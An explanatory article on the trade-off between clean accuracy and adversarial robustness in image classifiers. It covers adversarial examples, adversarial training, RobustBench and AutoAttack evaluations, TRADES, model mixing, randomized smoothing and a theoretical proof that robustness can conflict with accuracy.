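# The trade-off between reliability and security in machine learning

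## What reliability and security mean, and how adversarial training works

Machine-learning models that are hard to fool on purpose tend to do somewhat worse on ordinary inputs. This is the trade-off between security and reliability. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training program fits to examples, such as labelled photographs or past weather paired with what followed. Its builders usually test it on more examples of the same kind, which tells them little about how it will perform when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The best-studied defence, adversarial training, is to train the model on inputs altered in this way. Afterwards, small changes to the input usually change the model's output less. This makes the model harder to fool, but it can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and change how confident the model is.

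A reliable model is right on ordinary inputs, and its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Researchers measure the first property by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs the model gets right, and call the second calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain, and overconfident if it rains on only 50. A model can be accurate without being well calibrated, or the reverse. If it rains on 30% of days in a year, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. A classifier can be right 95 times in 100 and still put 99.9% confidence on each of its mistakes.

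Security means that a model keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs or training data. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes protection against the theft of models and training data. NIST warns there, without giving figures, that accuracy and robustness (maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances) "can be in tension with one another".

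### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

Research on these attacks began with spam filters. In 2004, two groups showed that spammers could get past simple filters by altering their messages, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. In 2013, groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently showed that neural networks could also be fooled, though many researchers had hoped they would be more resistant. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found an attack that was fast enough to compute during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed that idea into the method now known as adversarial training.

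An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who searched by computer for the smallest change that would turn a network's answer into a label they chose. They could make a well-known image classifier label almost anything an ostrich, with changes that a person can hardly see. The damage depends much more on the direction of a change than on its size. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits barely legible but accuracy still at 51%.

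Changed conditions, such as fog on a camera lens or a new scanner in a hospital, may alter the inputs a great deal, but nobody has chosen the change to do the most harm. A defence against attacks therefore may not help with changed conditions, or vice versa. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a guarantee of robustness may need assumptions about the attacker that natural shifts in the data do not imply.

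Those assumptions make up the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and is able to change. No model is secure against an attacker without limits. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can identify. So the threat model usually includes a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make.

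Attacks also differ in when they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data before the model learns from it. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor by adding a small patch to some of the training pictures and giving them all the same false label. The trained model then assigns that label to any picture with the patch. Adversarial training defends against evasion. Poisoning requires other measures, such as screening the training data for suspicious examples.

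Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and parameters, a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. A black-box attacker can still build a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the adversarial examples also fool the original. Szegedy and colleagues found that they often do, but the rate varied widely. Between 2% and 87% of the adversarial examples made for one digit classifier also fooled another. Not knowing the model does make attacks less effective. One of Mądry and colleagues' defended networks had 50.0% accuracy when they aimed an attack at it directly, and 64.2% when they prepared the same attack on an independently trained copy.

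Most of the research assumes a white-box attacker who can change each pixel only slightly. This assumption tests defences against a worst case but describes actual attackers poorly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing perturbations.

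### Why small changes add up

How can a change too small to see overturn an answer? The simplest case is a linear score, in which the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 inputs. Suppose that each runs from 0 to 1, that the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and that the attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the little effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

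$$\varepsilon \times \text{average absolute weight} \times \text{number of inputs} = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, that is enough to raise its confidence from 38% to 62%, which changes its answer from "no" to "yes". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal in size, the typical effect of random changes grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here it is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

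Goodfellow and colleagues, who set out this argument, tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was generous, allowing each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range, but people can still read the digits. For neural networks they proposed the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as if it were linear around the given input. The attacker computes the gradient, which is how fast the error grows as each input value rises, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the error. One of their networks then got 89.4% of the digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so the attack ruined its calibration as well as its accuracy.

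*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. But many networks consist of linear pieces joined at creases, and tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an input and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, with more creases along the attacker's direction than along a random one. Linearity is therefore at best part of the reason, although the 2014 paper's arithmetic is correct for linear scores and its attack works on deep networks.

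### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a model to inputs altered to cause the most error within the budget. Mądry and colleagues state the aim in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ the attacker's change, which can move each input by at most ε. The loss grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the change that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the defender looks for the parameters that make this worst loss smallest on average (the E) over the inputs the model is likely to receive. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

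In practice, a program alternates between the two problems. Mądry and colleagues' recipe for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, uses a budget of 8 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255 and seven attack steps of size 2. The program starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it runs the picture through the network, works backwards to find out whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss, and moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. For example, if a value was 120 in the original picture, the attacker may move it anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and raising it increases the loss each time, the first step takes it to 125 and the second to 127. The third would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the program sets it back to 128. This correction is the projection in the attack's name, projected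 gradient descent. After the seventh step, the program treats the altered picture as an ordinary training example with its true label and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it. It then attacks the next pictures using the new parameters.

That last adjustment to the parameters may also change which alteration is the worst, so it may not reduce the loss under attack. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, rules out this problem when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks of this kind meet neither condition, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in their training runs.

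Seven steps are also not guaranteed to find the worst alteration. To see how much the search missed, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

Adversarial training does little good if the search for adversarial examples is careless. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on random noise of the full budget, and it still got 86.2% of their adversarial digits wrong, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found that, with a large budget, networks trained against Goodfellow's one-step attack learned to resist only that attack and failed against the seven-step one. Published defences have repeatedly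 failed in the same way, and Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that broke thirteen of them. Researchers therefore define robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the strongest attack *tried* within the budget, so a better attack can only lower it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached a robust accuracy of 45.8%, compared with zero for an ordinary network, but its clean accuracy was about eight points lower.

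The method is also slow. Each attack step needs a full pass forwards and backwards through the network, about as much work as a step of ordinary training, so seven attack steps and one update take roughly eight times the usual computation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put the seven-step recipe at 5,418 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training. They avoided most of the extra time by using the same backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels, then updating both at once. They went over each batch of pictures several times in a row and cut the number of passes through the data to match. With eight repeats, the training took 785 minutes and gave a robust accuracy of 46.8%, slightly better than the slow recipe. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), even this "free" method needs over ten hours for CIFAR-10,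 while well-tuned ordinary training takes minutes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes in favour of adversarial training that the finished model runs as fast as any other of its size.

### Smoothness

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on how gently a function responds. It is the smallest L for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot \|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. For f(x) = 3x it is 3: move the input by 0.1 and the output moves by 0.3. A smaller constant means a smoother function. For the linear score above, if the size of a change is the largest change to any one input, the constant is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72. Multiply that by 8/255 and the 0.96 comes out again.

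For a classifier that picks the class with the highest score, the margin is the gap between that score and the runner-up. A change of size ε can lower the highest score by at most Lε and raise the runner-up by at most Lε, so the answer cannot change as long as ε is smaller than margin/(2L). *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives this condition for budgets that limit the change to each pixel. The required margin is proportional to L. With L at 30.72 and a budget of 8/255, the margin must exceed about 1.93.

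Smoothness alone does not make a model robust, though. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces L to a tenth, but it shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the attacker succeeds exactly as often as before. The model has to keep its classes well apart while its scores change slowly, which is harder than ordinary classification. Its boundary has to avoid a whole box of possible alterations around each training example, so it may have to be much more intricate than one that only has to pass between the examples themselves. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against strong attacks failed to learn such a boundary and ended up giving the same answer to every input.

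Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every network, and researchers use upper bounds instead. Adversarial training smooths the model without computing L, but only near the training examples and as a by-product. Shafahi and colleagues report that it flattens the loss around an input, though they illustrate this with plots for only two images. Mądry and colleagues' attacks reached much lower losses on defended networks, which is consistent with this flattening.

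The drawback of a smooth function follows from the same inequality. Suppose the true answer jumps by 1 between two inputs that lie 0.1 apart. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 3 can change by at most 0.3 over that distance, so its errors at the two points add up to at least 0.7, and at one of them it is wrong by at least 0.35, however much training data it has. How often such jumps occur depends on the subject. Szegedy and colleagues observed that an invisible change to a photograph does not normally turn a cat into a dog, so an image classifier should in principle lose little accuracy by being smooth. A weather model would lose more, because a slight difference in today's air can lead to a different storm next week.

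## Image recognition: what robustness costs in accuracy

Image recognition has the best measurements of how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. Researchers have tested nearly two hundred defended networks on the same pictures, with the same attacks and perturbation budgets. Most tests use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten and a hundred classes respectively. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

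### How RobustBench and AutoAttack test a model

Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a large network exactly, because checking every allowed change to a picture is NP-hard. Researchers instead estimate it by attacking the network, and a weak attack gives too high a figure. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to adjust, as a minimum test for every new defence. They used it to retest over 50 networks from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but two. For 13 networks, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

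AutoAttack begins with a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, the algorithm checks whether enough steps have increased the loss. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

It then repeats the search with a different loss, because the usual one can fail. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its answers, but it pushes the network's confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attacker then has no direction to follow, and the network looks secure when it is not. Croce and Hein's replacement divides the gap between two scores by another such gap, so the constant cancels out. Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and Square Attack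 uses no gradients, only the network's outputs for up to 5,000 altered pictures. Each attack runs only on the pictures the previous ones failed on, and the network gets credit for a picture only if all four fail.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the public leaderboard *RobustBench* on this test, with a white-box attacker and fixed budgets. In the most popular category, ℓ∞, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 on the CIFAR collections and 4/255 on ImageNet. In another, ℓ2, the budget limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 0.5.

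The leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are zero, networks whose answers are partly random, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These designs often stop the standard attacks from working without making the network much harder to fool. AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a network that meets the rules. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one run, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack finds noticeably more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks, which should do at least as well because they use more information about the network.

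### What 186 defended networks lose

RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of each defended network but not what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares each of the 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with several ordinarily trained ones, including the most accurate on record for the same images and, where available, one with the same architecture. The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The gaps below are average losses of clean accuracy, in percentage points.

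| Test | Defended networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) | 29.5 |
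| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) | 17.9 |

For a network that would otherwise classify 96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, losing 7.6 percentage points of accuracy nearly triples the errors, from 4 in every 100 images to 11.6.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high. Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for about half of the architectures, so he used a related architecture as a proxy. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which he lists as 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the proxy's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary network of the same family, WideResNet-28-10, gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average of 14.0 points over exact matches is safer, though it covers only ten networks.

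Other weaknesses in the comparisons make the matched gaps too small. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR networks were trained on extra images, and RobustBench does not count computer-generated images as extra. The ordinary networks matched to them mostly used plain training recipes. On ImageNet, Bunzel used the original published versions of the ordinary networks rather than later versions with improved training.

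The gap to the best ordinary network has the opposite problem, because it also reflects differences in architecture and data. Some of the best ordinary networks learned from hundreds of millions of additional pictures. Bunzel tried to filter out these networks, but the top score stayed the same to two decimals on all three collections, so the filter seems to have missed them. Some of the study's figure captions also contradict its tables, which are more reliable. One caption puts every defended CIFAR-10 network below 64% clean accuracy, but their average is 87.5%.

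The best defended networks lose less accuracy than the leaderboard average, which also includes old defences and networks designed to be small or quick to train. The most robust CIFAR-10 network uses MeanSparse, a method that makes an already trained network more robust by thinning out its internal signals. It has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack. Smaller ordinary networks of the same family reach 95% to 96% clean accuracy, so the loss is perhaps two points, or 5.9 compared with the best ordinary network of any kind. On ImageNet, where the attacker's budget per pixel is half as large, the most robust network has 78.8% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary network. With the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the best defended network reaches 95.51% clean accuracy, slightly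 above its proxy. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task and the attacker's budget.

RobustBench's newest entry dates from 2024, so these figures do not cover the last two years.

### Adjusting the balance

Designers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The best-known way to do so is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple observation. A network fails on an attacked picture either because it was already wrong about the original or because it was right and the attacker could push the picture across a nearby boundary. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

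$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for the picture x, and y is the correct label. The left-hand term rewards correct predictions on unaltered pictures. The right-hand term penalizes any change in the prediction when the picture is altered within the budget, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction for the altered picture with the correct label, while TRADES compares it with the prediction for the original. The penalty therefore directly encourages smooth predictions near the training examples, and it needs no labels.

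Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with ten different values of β, the weight on robustness. At β = 0.1 it had 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy, and at β = 5 it had 81.72% and 50.64%. As β increased, the network gained less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it lost. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by about 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6. These robust accuracies come from a 20-step gradient attack, so AutoAttack would probably lower them. On handwritten digits, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

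Another approach is to keep two networks, one ordinary and one robust, and mix their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, add up the probabilities that the two networks give to each class:

$$\text{mixed probability} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{ordinary} + \alpha \times \text{robust}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \alpha \le 1$$

Mixing the two networks works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the robust network's weight, α, is 0.6 and the ordinary network always puts 100% on its chosen class, as it does in MixedNUTS. Given an unaltered picture of a dog, the robust network puts 45% on "cat" and 40% on "dog", while the ordinary network chooses "dog". "Dog" wins with 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64, against 0.27 for "cat". If an attacker alters the picture so that the ordinary network chooses "frog",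 but the robust network still puts 85% on "dog" and 5% on "frog", "dog" wins by 0.51 to 0.43. In general, the attacker cannot change the mixed answer as long as the robust network's top class stays the same and leads the runner-up by at least (1 − α)/α, here 0.67.

MixedNUTS passes the robust network's scores through a formula with three adjustable numbers to widen the difference between confident and hesitant answers. Neither network needs retraining. On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust network and only 0.87 points less robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

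This is a much better trade-off than raising or lowering β gives, but it has drawbacks. Each picture has to go through two networks. The formula also deliberately distorts the stated confidence to get more answers right, not to make the confidence more trustworthy. Setting the ordinary network's confidence to 100% leaves it without a usable gradient, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore designed attacks to get round this, and the robust accuracies above depend on how good those attacks are.

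In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) combine the parameters of two networks instead of their answers. They train one copy of a network on unaltered pictures and another on attacked ones, keep a running average of the two sets of parameters, and periodically restart both copies from that average. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than an ordinary one. They also use this method to address a conflict between defences, since training against ℓ∞ attacks typically weakens a network against ℓ2 attacks.

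Some of the lost accuracy may bring no gain in security. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified training pictures that a network classified correctly but that an attacker could get misclassified with a change one-tenth the usual maximum size. When they used much weaker attacks on only those pictures during training, clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed. When they weakened the attacks on all the other pictures instead, robustness fell sharply. Full-strength attacks on borderline pictures therefore seem to complicate the network's decision boundary without improving robustness.

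Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, reached a similar view from different evidence. In an adversarially trained network, the scores moved less on pictures where the attack succeeded than on pictures where it failed. They conclude that training holds the scores too still on difficult pictures, when it should move the decision boundary away from them. Their evidence is weaker, because a picture whose top two scores are nearly tied changes label after a small movement, and the successful attacks may include many such pictures. Both groups built new training methods on their findings and report better clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods, on small pictures and mid-sized networks.

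### More data and larger models

The biggest gains have come from more training pictures and larger networks. Today's most robust CIFAR-10 network has nearly 30 points more robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, even though it was tested against a stronger attack, and its clean accuracy is also higher. Across the leaderboard, networks with higher robust accuracy often have higher clean accuracy. This is consistent with the TRADES experiment, which changed only the weight. Better data and larger networks improve both accuracies, and designers then choose how much of the gain goes to each.

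Extra pictures help even without labels, because the TRADES penalty does not use labels. The pictures can also be synthetic (made by an image generator). In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, trained with extra real pictures, had 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy. An entry from the same paper used a million synthetic pictures and no extra real ones, and reached 88.50% and 64.58%, which is nearly four points lower on clean accuracy and about two lower on robust accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two networks also differed in depth. Croce and colleagues concluded at the time that extra data eases the trade-off but that every highly robust ℓ∞ network still had noticeably lower clean accuracy. VanillaBench found the same for later entries. The average clean accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 networks rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 91.4% for those from 2024.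 On ImageNet it rose from 62.6% to 77.4%.

The effect of network size alone is harder to judge. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points each time the number of parameters grows tenfold, from nearly 50% for a compact network to under 15% for a very large one. But its tests used random noise, masks, pasted objects and changes such as blur or drawing style, and did not compute the worst change for each network. The result suggests that larger networks are more reliable under changed conditions, but it is weak evidence that they are more secure.

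Adversarial training takes less computation when it starts from a network that has already learned from many ordinary pictures. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that most of the adjustment happens in very few parameters. In one image network, 5% of the parameters received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting those parameters to zero in the finished network cut its robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these parameters matter for recognition in general and not only for resisting attacks. Training only the most affected parameters and freezing the rest gave that network better robust accuracy than training all of them, and came close on two others.

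The method saves memory, but its baseline is far below the best results. The fully adjusted network reaches 85.04% clean and 43.60% robust accuracy, compared with 93.6% and 75.28% for the leaderboard's best, and its robust accuracy was measured with an attack weaker than AutoAttack. Other recent improvements also start from modest baselines. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against a set of attacks by 4.99 points but modestly lowered its clean accuracy, which the paper calls "a common trade-off in adversarial training".

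### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee with a price

All these robust accuracies could fall if someone invents a better attack. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead. As *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes it, the program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and averages the predictions. In the standard version, the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the answer is the class predicted most often.

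Suppose there are two classes, and the winning class comes up with probability p. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, and the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

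The formula is easiest to understand when the boundary between the classes is flat. If the picture lies at a distance d from such a boundary, the noise leaves it on the right side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for d gives the formula. A flat boundary is provably the worst case, because for a given p no other shape lets a shorter change succeed. If only p is known about the network, no stronger guarantee is possible.

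With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. If σ is 0.5, the winner has 90% and the runner-up has 5%, the radius is 0.73. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes that the two-class formula is still safe to use, because when the winner has probability p, the runner-up can have at most 1 − p.

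Averaging over noise makes Φ⁻¹(p) a smooth function of the picture, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so more noise makes the function smoother. The radius is the shortest distance over which such a function can fall to zero, where the two classes tie.

The radius is the total length of the change, so it does not translate directly into a limit on each pixel value. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, well beyond a radius of 0.64. That radius covers such an attack only up to about 3/255 per value.

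More noise makes a larger radius possible because the program has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. Suppose it classifies 1,000 copies, all of them get the same answer, and its users accept a 0.1% risk of a false guarantee. They can then conclude only that p is at least 0.993, which caps the radius at about 2.5σ, however far the picture is from any boundary. The cap is about 0.6 for σ = 0.25 and 2.5 for σ = 1.

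But more noise also wipes out detail. In a simple example, one class occupies a strip one unit wide, the other class lies on both sides, and the network classifies every point correctly without noise. When noise with σ = 0.25 is added to a point at the centre of the strip, the point stays inside 95% of the time, and the guaranteed radius is 0.42. With σ = 0.5 it stays inside 68% of the time, and the radius shrinks to 0.24. With σ = 1 it stays inside only 38% of the time, so the smoothed network misclassifies the whole strip, even without an attack. A designer who wants large guarantees for easy pictures therefore has to accept mistakes on pictures whose class depends on fine differences.

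Researchers report the result as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a chosen size. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the perturbation budget was large.

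Much of the recent work aims to remove the noise before classification. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures, first cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary network then classifies it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces part of the remaining loss of accuracy to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, which leave the cleaned pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to handle these errors gave the best certified accuracy up to then on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

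Better denoising has not removed the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested several denoising systems on 250 ImageNet pictures with heavy noise (σ from 1 to 2), using a network that classifies 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Two of the systems had higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy when they took a vote over five denoised versions of a picture instead of using one.

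## Whether the conflict is unavoidable: a problem simple enough to prove

The defended networks on RobustBench lose clean accuracy on average, but a leaderboard cannot show whether a better training method would avoid the loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues settled the question for one artificial problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They specified the data completely, so they could prove a limit on every possible classifier. Much of the later argument is about whether photographs resemble that artificial data.

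### One strong feature and many weak ones

The classifier must guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It sees one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 51.2% of the time, so one weak feature is nearly useless on its own.

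Together, though, the weak features predict the label better than the strong one does. Their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise in each. The attacker moves all the weak features against the label, so their average is centred on −0.03 times the label, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

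Perhaps a cleverer classifier could combine the two and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ is now an error rate, not the attacker's change), and the budget ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

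The proof depends on the inputs where the strong and weak features disagree. On ordinary inputs this happens 5% of the time, and the weak features are then the reliable ones. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite, so they disagree with the strong feature 95% of the time, and the strong feature is then the reliable one. The classifier cannot distinguish these two situations. If it follows the strong feature in a fraction a of disagreements, it gets 0.05a of ordinary inputs wrong and 0.95a of attacked inputs right, and the factor of 19 is the ratio of these two numbers. It could also predict the opposite label when both kinds of feature agree, but that loses far more clean accuracy than it gains in robustness.

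More training data would not help, because the theorem holds even for a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distribution. Reducing the attacker's budget would help. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the average stays two standard deviations on the right side of zero, and the averaging classifier still gets 97.7% right.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

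### Weak features in photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs also contain such weak features. A feature here is any number f(x) computed from a picture x and scaled to average zero. Each picture has a label y of +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes y·f(x) as small as the allowed changes to each picture permit. The paper calls useful features that fail this second test non-robust.

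In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled. A network trained on it still classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. It must have learned mostly from the nearly invisible alterations, although a later analysis by Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy. In a harder version, all the pictures of one class got the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on normal test pictures. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

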